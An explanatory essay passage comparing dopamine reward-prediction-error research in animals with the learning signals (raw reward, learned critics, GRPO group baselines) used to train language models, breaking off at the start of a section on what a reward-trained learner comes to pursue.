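*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched recordings from monkeys to the TD error. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. Several days later, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired a burst after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped at the moment the juice would have come.

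These responses fit the bottom row of the table. The neurons had stopped responding to the juice even though it was still a reward, so the reward hypothesis would not explain the responses even if the light had become a reward in its own right.

Each response appeared in 55% to 80% of the neurons. These percentages don't measure how closely the neurons' firing followed the TD equation. Dudhabhate and Costa see these percentages as an early sign that dopamine neurons are not all alike. Later work found many that don't signal errors. The clearest error signals come from neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

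The dip shows that the neurons' input includes the expected time of the juice. To reproduce this, Schultz and colleagues gave the light a separate weight for each time step after it came on. They also cite an experiment that moved the juice by half a second. When the juice came late, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. When it came early, their firing rose but did not dip afterwards. The simplest version of the model would produce a dip in both cases, because the weights for the later steps still predict juice. The brain must somehow cancel the prediction once the juice has come.

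Conditioning tests also indicate that dopamine carries error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes recordings after a blocking procedure. The blocked cue had often come before a reward, but firing did not dip when the reward was left out after that cue, and the neurons fired a burst when it was given. In conditioned inhibition, firing did not dip when no reward followed the inhibitor, and the neurons fired strongly when one did. A neuron that signalled reward alone would respond to the same reward in the same way after any cue.

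Most of these tasks are poor tests of long-term value because they involve a single reward a second or two away. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more informative task with several steps, in which dopamine neurons in monkeys reflected the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the prediction of that sum. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the discounted sum was highest in the middle. The neurons' responses closely followed the TD error calculated from this sum, and an error based only on immediate reward would have had a different shape.

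Other recordings are harder to explain as prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 finding that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the standard TD error should be close to zero. A TD model can produce such ramps if value rises more and more steeply near the goal, but some researchers think the ramps reflect value or motivation rather than error.

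### Adding dopamine to an expected reward

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning. To show that, experimenters have to change the dopamine signal. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) did this in rats with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

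The experiment adapted Kamin's blocking design, with sugar water in place of shock. For about two weeks, a 30-second sound signalled to 28 rats that they could get sugar water by putting their heads into a port. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the sound, so the sound should have blocked learning about the light. In one group, a laser stimulated dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. A second group got the same laser pulses but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to them, and a third got real stimulation between trials.

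A day later, the researchers showed the rats the flashing light alone, without sugar water. On the first trial, rats that had received dopamine stimulation with the sugar water spent clearly more time at the port than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference was only a trend (p = 0.055), perhaps because responding falls quickly when no reward comes.

The team then tried to prevent extinction. Thirty-one rats learned that a sound signalled sugar water, which the researchers then replaced with plain water. Rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water kept going to the port much more than the controls did. In a further test with no liquid at all, stimulation at the expected time again slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still went to the port sooner and stayed longer than the controls did.

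These results may not show that dopamine is an error, because the laser could simply have added a second reward. Steinberg and colleagues tested one version of this objection by giving rats two flavours of sugar water and pairing one with stimulation. The rats didn't come to prefer that flavour, so stimulation had apparently not made the drink better. But the test may not rule out the objection, because the stimulation came while the rats were drinking, and a learning signal might mainly strengthen whatever comes before it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that within 20 to 25 repetitions, monkeys did come to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation over one followed by juice alone.

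Steinberg and colleagues also argue against a separate link between the flashing light and the stimulation. They say such a link would need its own error, and separate errors can't explain blocking. This argument isn't decisive, because a rat with one shared error would also learn about the light if the stimulation were an unexpected extra reward.

The stronger argument combines the stimulation with the recordings. The control rats got as much sugar water after the flashing light as the stimulated rats did, but learned little about the light. Recordings show that an expected reward causes little or no dopamine response, and adding the missing burst restored the learning. Raw reward can't explain why the burst is normally missing. However, the stimulation came at the time of the reward, when an immediate-reward error and a TD error are the same, so the experiment doesn't show how far ahead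 the rats' predictions reached.

### Is the burst at the cue a prediction or an error?

The burst at the cue distinguishes the TD error, but it might carry the prediction itself, V, rather than the change in prediction. The two are almost the same size when the value before the cue is 0.

*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes half of an experiment that Etienne Maes and colleagues published in 2020 to separate the two accounts. (This is not the Maes group that failed to find blocking.) Sixteen rats learned that a cue signalled food. In the second-order test, two new sounds each came before this food cue, without any food. With one sound, a laser suppressed the dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the food cue. With the other, the suppression came later, between trials.

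Rats later responded less to the first of these sounds, so the burst at the food cue had been necessary for learning about what came before it. The difference was modest (p = 0.03, one-sided), but a separate group of rats showed the same result. Both explanations predict this result, because suppressing the burst would remove either the TD error that drives learning about the new sound or the prediction the brain needs to calculate that error.

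The same rats also took part in a blocking test, which could distinguish the explanations. The food cue now came on with a new sound, and food followed. If the burst at the start of the cue carried the prediction, suppressing it would make the food unexpected, and the rats would learn about the sound. If the burst was an error, the prediction would remain elsewhere in the brain and still block learning about the sound. The rats learned no more about this sound than about one trained with the suppression applied between trials, and they responded more to an unblocked control sound.

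This is good evidence that the burst at a cue works as an error and can train predictions about events one step earlier, as bootstrapping requires. It doesn't show whether the rats learned a value or learned that one event follows another.

### The drug hypothesis

If learning stops when predictions cancel the dopamine signal, a drug that releases dopamine directly could keep it going. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this idea into a model. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by acting on the brain's chemistry, whatever the user expects. Redish therefore added a surge, D, to the TD error and did not let the total fall below D:

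δ = the larger of [r + γV(next state) − V(present state) + D] and D

His full version also discounts by the time spent in each state. With a natural reward, D is 0, so he uses the ordinary TD error. With a drug, the error is always positive, so the value of whatever leads to the drug grows with every dose.

In one of his simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1, which predictions could cancel, and a surge of 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.2, once the ordinary reward is fully predicted, each dose adds 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 to the value of the state before it. Another 200 doses would add 1, doubling the drug's learned value. The surge adds direct reinforcement to an error rule, so the learned value depends on the number of doses. The learner eventually rejects larger natural rewards in favour of the drug, so it no longer maximises its return.

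The model explains why drug use responds less to rising costs than the pursuit of natural rewards does, although a user may still choose a large enough alternative reward over the drug. It also predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one when the drug arrives. Redish cites an experiment that found both in rats given cocaine. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* adds that mice press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and some keep doing so even when each stimulation comes with a foot shock.

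Redish made a more specific prediction from the model, that cocaine should not show blocking. Even when one cue already predicts the drug, the animal should still learn about a second cue because cocaine still causes a dopamine surge. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur.

That result counts against a large surge, but less strongly against a small one. With Redish's figures, a new cue would gain 0.04 over eight trials when presented alongside a cue that already predicted the drug, compared with about 0.5 if neither cue had predicted it before. An experimenter would probably interpret the smaller gain as blocking.

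Reducing the dose is a better test. Under Redish's equation, a smaller dose than expected still gives a positive error, however small D is, so an animal could never learn that its drug had got worse. Marks, Kearns and colleagues found that animals could learn this (*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, 2010). Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that cocaine produces an error no prediction can cancel, at least in the simple form Redish proposed.

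Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values grow without limit. He simulated a version in which each dose reduced the effect of dopamine by 1%, and the values stayed finite while the learner behaved much as before. This change helps with runaway values but not with the reduced dose, which would still produce a positive error.

### A circuit that calculates the difference

For a long time, nobody knew how the brain calculated a TD error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, traced much of the calculation to a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons, cells in the nucleus accumbens that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor.

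The researchers first trained mice by stimulating their dopamine axons after an odour instead of giving them water. Over time, the dopamine neurons' responses began to follow the pattern of a TD error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the D1 neurons came to respond more to odours that predicted the stimulation, as they do when mice learn about natural rewards.

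The team then stimulated the D1 neurons directly. The dopamine neurons fired more at first and then, after a short delay, less. The initial rise was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, and some connect directly to dopamine neurons. If D1 activity represents value, the rise reflects the current value, and the fall subtracts the value from a moment earlier.

Suppose the rise has a weight of 0.9 and the fall a weight of 1. When a light raises D1 activity from 0 to 1, the dopamine signal is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the juice is due, D1 activity returns to 0 and the signal from the loop is 0 − 1 = −1. If the juice comes, it adds 1 and brings the dopamine signal to 0. If it doesn't, the signal stays at −1. These are the TD values in the table at the start, and the ratio of the rise's weight to the fall's sets the discount factor.

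The mice did not have to learn the subtraction. When Campbell and colleagues imposed various patterns of activity on the D1 neurons of untrained mice, the dopamine neurons fired according to the approximate TD error of each pattern. On this account, the circuit that compares values is present from the start, and experience changes the values it receives. The fast and slow pathways that Lochner and colleagues propose in the insect brain would perform the same subtraction.

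The experiment doesn't show that the loop works alone. Kauê Costa, who was not involved, told Mesa that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. He also noted that the researchers measured facial movements, and said the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed the animals' choices. We also can't infer how far ahead mice can predict in practice from a discount factor set by the circuit, because a value can include distant rewards only if the mouse can learn it and can represent the steps in between.

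### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit doesn't rule out his theory, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), which also involves a difference between successive states. A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas an animal in ANCCR looks back from a reward and learns which cues tend to come before it. In this theory, dopamine signals whether an event is linked to a meaningful cause or outcome, rather than an error in predicted value. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), reported eight tests in which every animal's dopamine signals fitted ANCCR and conflicted with TD learning.

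Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment on mice. At first, odour A led to water 75% of the time, and the mice got no water without it. Some mice then began to get extra water without warning, as often as they got it after odour A. Others got the same amount of extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled it.

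In both groups, the backward measure, the share of rewards that came after odour A, fell from all to half. The usual forward measure, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, also fell equally, from 0.75 to 0.25. But only the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell much more than the other group's, which fell slightly.

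A TD error can explain this in much the same way that a shared error explains Rescorla's contingency result. Uncued water makes the time between trials more valuable, so odour A brings a smaller improvement. If odour C always precedes the extra water, odour C can gain that value instead.

The explanation depends on how mice represent the time between trials. A TD model with no value between trials predicted no difference, and one that tracked time perfectly wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. TD theorists can therefore, to some extent, choose whichever representation fits the data. But Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained with TD errors developed representations much like the one that worked best, which makes the choice look less arbitrary.

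Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report a result that is harder for TD learning to explain in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*. Their rats learned that one sound was followed by grain pellets half the time and another by sugar water half the time. The researchers then also gave one of these rewards for free between trials. The rats and their dopamine neurons responded less to the sound paired with that reward than to the other sound. If the free reward had only raised the value of the time between trials, it should have affected both sounds equally.

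Water was the only reward in Qian and colleagues' experiment, so it doesn't directly answer this. A TD learner with a separate value for each kind of reward might answer it, and Dudhabhate and Costa note that several groups have proposed such models for other reasons. The original theory's single number would then become several, each of which could still cover later rewards. If ANCCR is right instead, dopamine helps an animal find the causes of reward. The animal could then act for the long term by following chains of causes, but no dopamine neuron would carry an error in the return.

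### A learning rate, or a push to act

Both of those theories concern what an animal knows about cues. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine helps train a policy. They gave thirsty mice a tone, then sweetened water a second later. The water came whatever the mice did, but the mice still got faster at collecting it, partly by preparing before it arrived and partly by reacting sooner.

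Coddington and colleagues compared a simple value-learning model with a REINFORCE-type model that had the same number of adjustable parameters. The policy model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better. They then built a fuller model in which the learner updates its policy from a performance error, the difference between how long it took to collect the water and how long it expected to take. Dopamine sets the size of the update but not its direction:

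change in policy = dopamine × performance error × recent activity

The simulated mice ended up slower when dopamine carried the performance error instead of the learning rate. Real mice that differed in their dopamine responses to the first rewards also differed in what they had learned hundreds of trials later. Over 800 trials, the dopamine response to water in the nucleus accumbens did not shrink significantly, even as the response to the tone grew. A learned prediction should have shrunk the response to water, as it did in Qian and colleagues' mice.

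This account has difficulty explaining extinction. If dopamine only made animals learn faster from whatever error they had, stimulating dopamine neurons when sugar water failed to arrive should have sped up extinction in Steinberg and colleagues' rats, but it slowed it. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite experiments in which briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error. A defender could reply that the performance error in the mouse model depends on how quickly the mouse collects the reward, which means little when no reward arrives.

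Under Coddington and colleagues' proposal, whether an animal learns for the long term would depend on what the performance error covers, so we could not infer it from dopamine. In this task, the error covers only the next drop of water. The proposal isn't direct reinforcement either, because the learner still compares what happened with what it expected.

Dopamine may also affect behaviour immediately, without any learning. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) found from data and models that dopamine directly influences how strongly animals respond to a cue. Experimenters usually treat a stronger response as a sign of a higher learned value, so a burst of dopamine that makes an animal lick more could look like learning.

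A direct effect can't be the only one, since Steinberg and colleagues' rats behaved differently a day after the stimulation ended. In Hennig and colleagues' model, the same reward prediction error both trains values and drives the response. Long-term value could therefore still shape the signal, but response strength would be a less reliable measure of that value.

### Errors about cues that have no value

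The last challenge is that the error that dopamine carries may not be about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any food. At first, every cue triggered dopamine release, as new things usually do. The responses to all four cues faded with repetition, but those to B and D, which the rats could now predict, faded faster and further.

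When the researchers reversed the order in five other rats, B and D came without warning and the dopamine responses to them returned at once. This rules out simple boredom with B and D.

Costa and colleagues also swapped the pairs in a third group of six rats, so that A led to D and C led to B. The dopamine response returned, although each cue still came after another familiar cue and the amount of novelty had hardly changed. The groups were small, but a single prediction of reward has trouble explaining this result, even if new things are mildly rewarding and A had come to predict the small reward of seeing B.

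Stimulation experiments support the same conclusion. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. The rats linked the cues before the stimulation to the events that followed, but the cues didn't gain value of their own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine simply adds value to whatever came before it, and it allows another interpretation of the unblocking and second-order experiments.

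Such errors could still help an animal act for the long term. After learning the neutral pairs, Costa and colleagues' rats learned that B led to food. In a final test they also went to the food port more for A than for C, although A had never come before food. They must have combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". When the researchers inactivated part of the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the rats still responded to B but no longer responded more to A than to C. An animal that learns this way can work out the value of a first step from what it knows about the steps that follow, without storing that value in advance.

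## Which signal trains present AI systems?

Whoever writes an AI system's training program chooses its learning signal, so we can look the signal up if the developer has published it. In animals, researchers have to infer it from recordings and behaviour. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which learn to solve problems by attempting them and getting a reward for success.

### An answer as a sequence of actions

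A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete. A checker then scores the answer, for example with 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. There is usually no discounting, so the return from every token is the final reward, R.

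The wait can be long. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek let a model write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. If the model learned about each token only from the reward that came with it, it would learn only about the last one. Developers therefore use R to calculate a signal for every token. The probabilities come from a score for each token, and training pushes the scores in this direction:

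change in score = α × signal × (a − p)

Here p is the token's probability, and a is 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for the others. This is the REINFORCE rule from the take-or-wait task, with many options instead of two. Training uses the reward only to change the model's weights, so whether a trained model seeks reward is a separate question.

### Raw reward

If the signal is R itself, a wrong answer leaves the model unchanged, and a correct one makes each of its tokens more likely. This amounts to collecting the model's correct answers and training it to imitate them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that this resembles supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts.

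DeepSeek used a version of this as one stage in training its R1 model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek selected the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained the model on them. This method is about as close to direct reinforcement as language-model training gets, and the record of what the model wrote acts as an eligibility trace that does not decay.

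### A learned critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually comes with a critic, which learns to predict R from an unfinished answer. Since there is no reward before the end, the TD error for most tokens is just the change in the critic's prediction, V(next state) − V(present state). For the last token it is R − V(present state). The signal for a token is the sum that Schulman and colleagues proposed, called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

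signal = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the TD error for that token, δ₁ the error for the next one, and so on. At λ = 1 this comes to R − V(present state), so the critic supplies only a baseline, and at λ = 0 it is δ₀ alone.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. With a limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the training objective provides no further incentive to raise that probability once it reaches 0.12.

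Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison write in *Le Critique* (2026) that a critic was once a standard part of training language models on human preferences. It was typically a copy of the model with an extra output for the prediction. Wen and colleagues give the usual λ as about 0.95. At that value, the final error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, 100 tokens before the end of an answer. The training signal for earlier tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions about the text that follows them.

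### The average of a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and every token in an answer gets the signal

(R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets a signal of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all 8 are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, much as Kamin's rats learned little about a light when they already expected the shock. Raw reward would reinforce all 8 answers again. The group signal is also zero if all 8 are wrong, so the model learns nothing from a problem that is far too hard.

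Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. A single correct answer among eight gets +2.65, but if seven of the eight are correct, each gets +0.38. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) explain in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that this division reweights the problems, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. In the same example, a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO's signals before the division are 0.75 and −0.25, which are seven eighths as large. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the ratio for a group of K answers is always (K − 1)/K. GRPO includes each answer's own reward in the average, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the chosen action, but the only effect is to make the steps slightly smaller.

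GRPO's signal is a prediction error, because the average reward of the group's finished answers is an estimate of V at the start of the answer. It doesn't involve bootstrapping, because the target includes no prediction about a later state. Wen and colleagues class GRPO as the λ = 1 case with one baseline for the whole answer. The signal still reflects long-term effects, because R depends on the whole answer. If a good choice of method in the first line leads to the right result 20,000 tokens later, the tokens in that line get the full signal.

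If we instead treat the whole answer as one action, the task is a contextual bandit and the same number is an immediate-reward error. The update doesn't change, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So whether GRPO learns from an immediate or a long-term error depends on what we count as an action.

The drawback is that good and bad parts of an answer get equal credit. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in three paragraphs. The critic predicts a reward of 0.25 before the first paragraph, 0.25 after it, and 0.75 after the second, which contains the key idea. If we treat each paragraph as one step and use the group from the example above, the signals are:

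| Signal | First paragraph | Second paragraph | Third paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first paragraph didn't improve the chance of success, and only the bottom row gives it no credit. But if the critic had failed to detect the key idea and still predicted 0.25 after the second paragraph, the third would have got all the credit.

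### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The reward came only from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to write longer answers and to check and revise its own work, although nothing rewarded this behaviour directly. This is strong evidence that a learner doesn't need TD errors to master a task with thousands of steps, at least if it can practise on millions of answers and starts with a capable model.

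R1-Zero was not compared with a version trained with a critic, but *DeepSeek-R1* compares GRPO with PPO on a smaller model and a set of maths problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, but came close with λ at 1. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished answer. PPO also needed more tuning, and its critic required extra memory and computation, so DeepSeek preferred GRPO.

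The harm in this comparison seems to have come from relying on the critic's later predictions. A critic used only as a baseline did little harm, but it helped too little to justify using it.

### The return of the critic

Several groups have since tried to get finer credit without this problem. One approach is to estimate intermediate values by trial. Wen and colleagues describe VinePPO, from 2025, which generates new endings from points in the middle of an answer and averages their rewards. This avoids bootstrapping, but it takes a large number of extra tokens. VAPO, also from 2025, keeps a learned critic and adjusts λ to the length of the answer, L:

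λ = 1 − 1/(cL)

where c is a constant. For the first token, the final error then has a weight of about e^(−1/c), however long the answer is. At c = 0.4, the value Qi and colleagues preferred, the weight is 0.08. At c = 1.5 it is 0.51.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve to find the causes of instability. A sound method should bring the reward on these problems close to 100%. PPO's reward collapsed even at λ = 1, and a different limit on probability changes fixed this. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and keeping the critic's predictions between 0 and 1, the range of possible rewards, restored stability.

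They also found that training the critic on the final reward worked better than training it on a target that included its own predictions. With the bootstrapped target, the critic soon explained nearly all the variation in its target, but the policy's training remained unstable. The critic was largely fitting its own predictions, which is a milder form of the problem in Baird's example. In a larger test on about 40,300 problems, their improved critic with one answer per problem beat a group baseline with 16 answers per problem, using the same total number of answers.

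The most detailed comparison is by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, for which it could run Python programs, and on software repairs. The GRPO version wrote eight answers per maths problem and the critic version wrote one, with 128 answers per batch in both cases. Both used the same new limit on probability changes. These are the percentages of problems solved:

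| Test | GRPO | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The critic did better on all five, but the set-up favoured it. Training was asynchronous, meaning the model kept changing while it wrote answers. A group has to wait for its slowest answer, by which time the others are out of date. A fairer comparison is with a version that also wrote one answer per problem but used the average of that problem's last eight rewards as its baseline. That version reached only 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. The gap isn't purely an effect of the baseline, though, because the critic version used the formula above with c = 1.5, which made its signal partly bootstrapped.

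Good results depended on training the critic carefully. Hou and colleagues updated it twice for every policy update, froze part of its network and trained it in advance on a large amount of data. A version of VAPO without their limit on probability changes collapsed after about 90 steps. The follow-up *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors a critic makes without that advance training as the central difficulty.

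Venkatraman and colleagues isolated the baseline's effect more cleanly by keeping λ at 1, so that the critic could affect only the noise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model two or three times with each method. An ordinary critic beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. Critics with extra information did better than ordinary ones on every task. The gain was largest in sudoku, where the critic could see the solved grid but the model could not. It is therefore hard to say which baseline is better in general, because that depends on how well the critic can predict.

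### Bootstrapping in larger steps

All these methods still need the final reward for every answer. Wen and colleagues removed that requirement for some problems by setting λ to 0. They had a 4-billion-parameter model continue unfinished mathematical proofs, each in 16 ways, for up to 10,000 tokens. The same model then acted as the critic and rated each continuation's chance of success. The training signal for each continuation was its rating minus the average of the 16 ratings, so the model could learn from a proof it never finished.

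This version passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% on 60 olympiad problems with 2.5 times less computation for generating answers, and eventually reached 20.6%. Another version replaced the group with a plain TD error, the rating after a continuation minus the rating before it, and did about as well. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first use of λ = 0 for language models with checkable rewards.

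The result depended on two precautions. The program used the critic on a problem only after the critic's ratings had proved accurate on that problem, and relied on final rewards until then. In a run without this check, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten steps, while a comparable run with the check had reached 15.3%. The length of the continuations also mattered. With continuations of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%, probably because the critic has less to judge in a short continuation.

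The gain over GRPO is only about two percentage points on a small test, so the experiment needs repeating. But given this gain, DeepSeek's poor result with λ = 0.95 may mainly reflect the difficulty of judging an answer token by token, rather than a general problem with bootstrapping.

### Correct answers or wrong answers?

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model learns from its successes and how much from its failures. They trained two models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems, using eight answers to each problem. One version learned only from correct answers, which received a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, which received −1. They also trained versions with PPO and GRPO.

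For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers improved the first attempt but made the answers more alike. With more than eight attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. Training on wrong answers alone improved the first attempt almost as much as the other methods did, and gave the best results of any method with 256 attempts. For the smaller model, training on correct answers brought no improvement. On the MATH test, training on wrong answers gave a first-attempt score of 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

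This is puzzling, because the two halves should produce the same average update. The chances of a correct and a wrong answer sum to 1, so a small change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. With rewards of 0 and 1, training only on correct answers corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong answers to a baseline of 1. A baseline doesn't alter the average update, so the difference must come from noise, the step size or details of the training program.

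Zhu and colleagues' analysis of single tokens suggests how noise could do this. Rewarding a correct answer makes its tokens more likely and all others less likely, including tokens that would have led to different correct answers. Penalising a wrong answer shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. A model that learns only from successes can therefore settle on whichever solutions it happened to find early, as learners with Cross's rule sometimes do. The smaller model could already score 94.5% when used in a different mode, so the experiment may show how to bring out existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

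A wrong answer can also contain good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares a model trained to imitate 19,000 correct answers with one trained to imitate 19,000 wrong answers to the same questions. The model trained on wrong answers improved substantially and trailed the other by only 5–10%. A signal that penalises every token in a wrong answer therefore penalises many useful steps.

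### Credit in long agent tasks

The problem grows when a model works as an agent, for example by searching the web or repairing software. In the tasks that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, each turn consists of some reasoning, an action such as a search, and its result. GRPO gives the same signal to everything the model wrote in every turn, so a lucky last search makes ten useless earlier ones more likely. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that early agents often learned with critics, but that at this scale critics take a lot of compute and are unstable to train when the only reward comes at the end.

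*TRACE* (2026) avoids this by using a critic that doesn't learn. Whenever the agent uses a tool, a fixed language model estimates how probable the known right answer is, given what the agent has found so far. TRACE converts these estimates into values and adds the changes between them, which have the form of TD errors, to GRPO's signal as extra rewards. The average score on four search tests rose from 29.5 with GRPO alone to 34.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The method needs tasks with short, known answers.

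Other methods compare steps without a critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for individual steps. It reports the highest average success among the methods it compares on ALFWorld and WebShop, two standard tests for agents.

A critic can do better with finer credit, although Wen and colleagues found the opposite with short continuations. Hou and colleagues found that after 400 training steps, a critic that judged every token led to 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two versions that judged whole turns led to 85.8% and 87.3%. Their signal always gave substantial weight to the final reward, which probably made it less sensitive to the critic's errors.

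### Robots and games

Outside language models, reinforcement learning still usually uses a learned critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists robotics, games and control as the typical domains for PPO with a value critic, and reasoning in language models as the typical domain for GRPO.

The tasks explain much of this difference. It is easy to give a language model the same prompt 16 times, but hard to return a walking robot to exactly the same stumble that often. The robot may also receive rewards throughout the task, such as for every metre it covers without falling, and the task may have no natural end. A TD error lets it learn from each step. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about language models that learn online, where a user typically responds to a single answer, so there is no group to average.

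### What developers publish

The most recent published methods don't all use the same signal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists with GRPO in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them by distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. This stage replaced an earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage. The distillation signal measures how far the model's probabilities are from a specialist's, so it is neither a reward nor a reward prediction error.

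GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained for agent tasks with Hou and colleagues' critic. The older form of PPO is also still used. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) trains models that work with images and text, and its PPO versions use a separate critic, a λ of 0.95 and a task reward on the final token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published which signal trains their current models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model, describes large-scale reinforcement learning, but the card doesn't name the learning rule. The open models show which signals can work at large scale, but not whether the leading closed models use a group average, a bootstrapped critic or something else.

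## Does a learner trained on long-term reward come to pursue it?

DeepSeek's training made R1-Zero more likely to give correct answers. But we can't tell from this whether the trained model aims at correct answers, at high scores or at something else that went along with both. "What a learner optimises" can mean at least three things:

- what its updates increase on average, such as the expected return in REINFORCE
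- what it stores as a prediction, such as the values V and Q
- what its behaviour aims at in new situations

A learner can increase reward without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible. REINFORCE raises the expected return without storing a prediction of it. A Rescorla–Wagner learner stores a prediction of reward, but its updates make that prediction more accurate and do not increase the reward.

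### The same training, different aims

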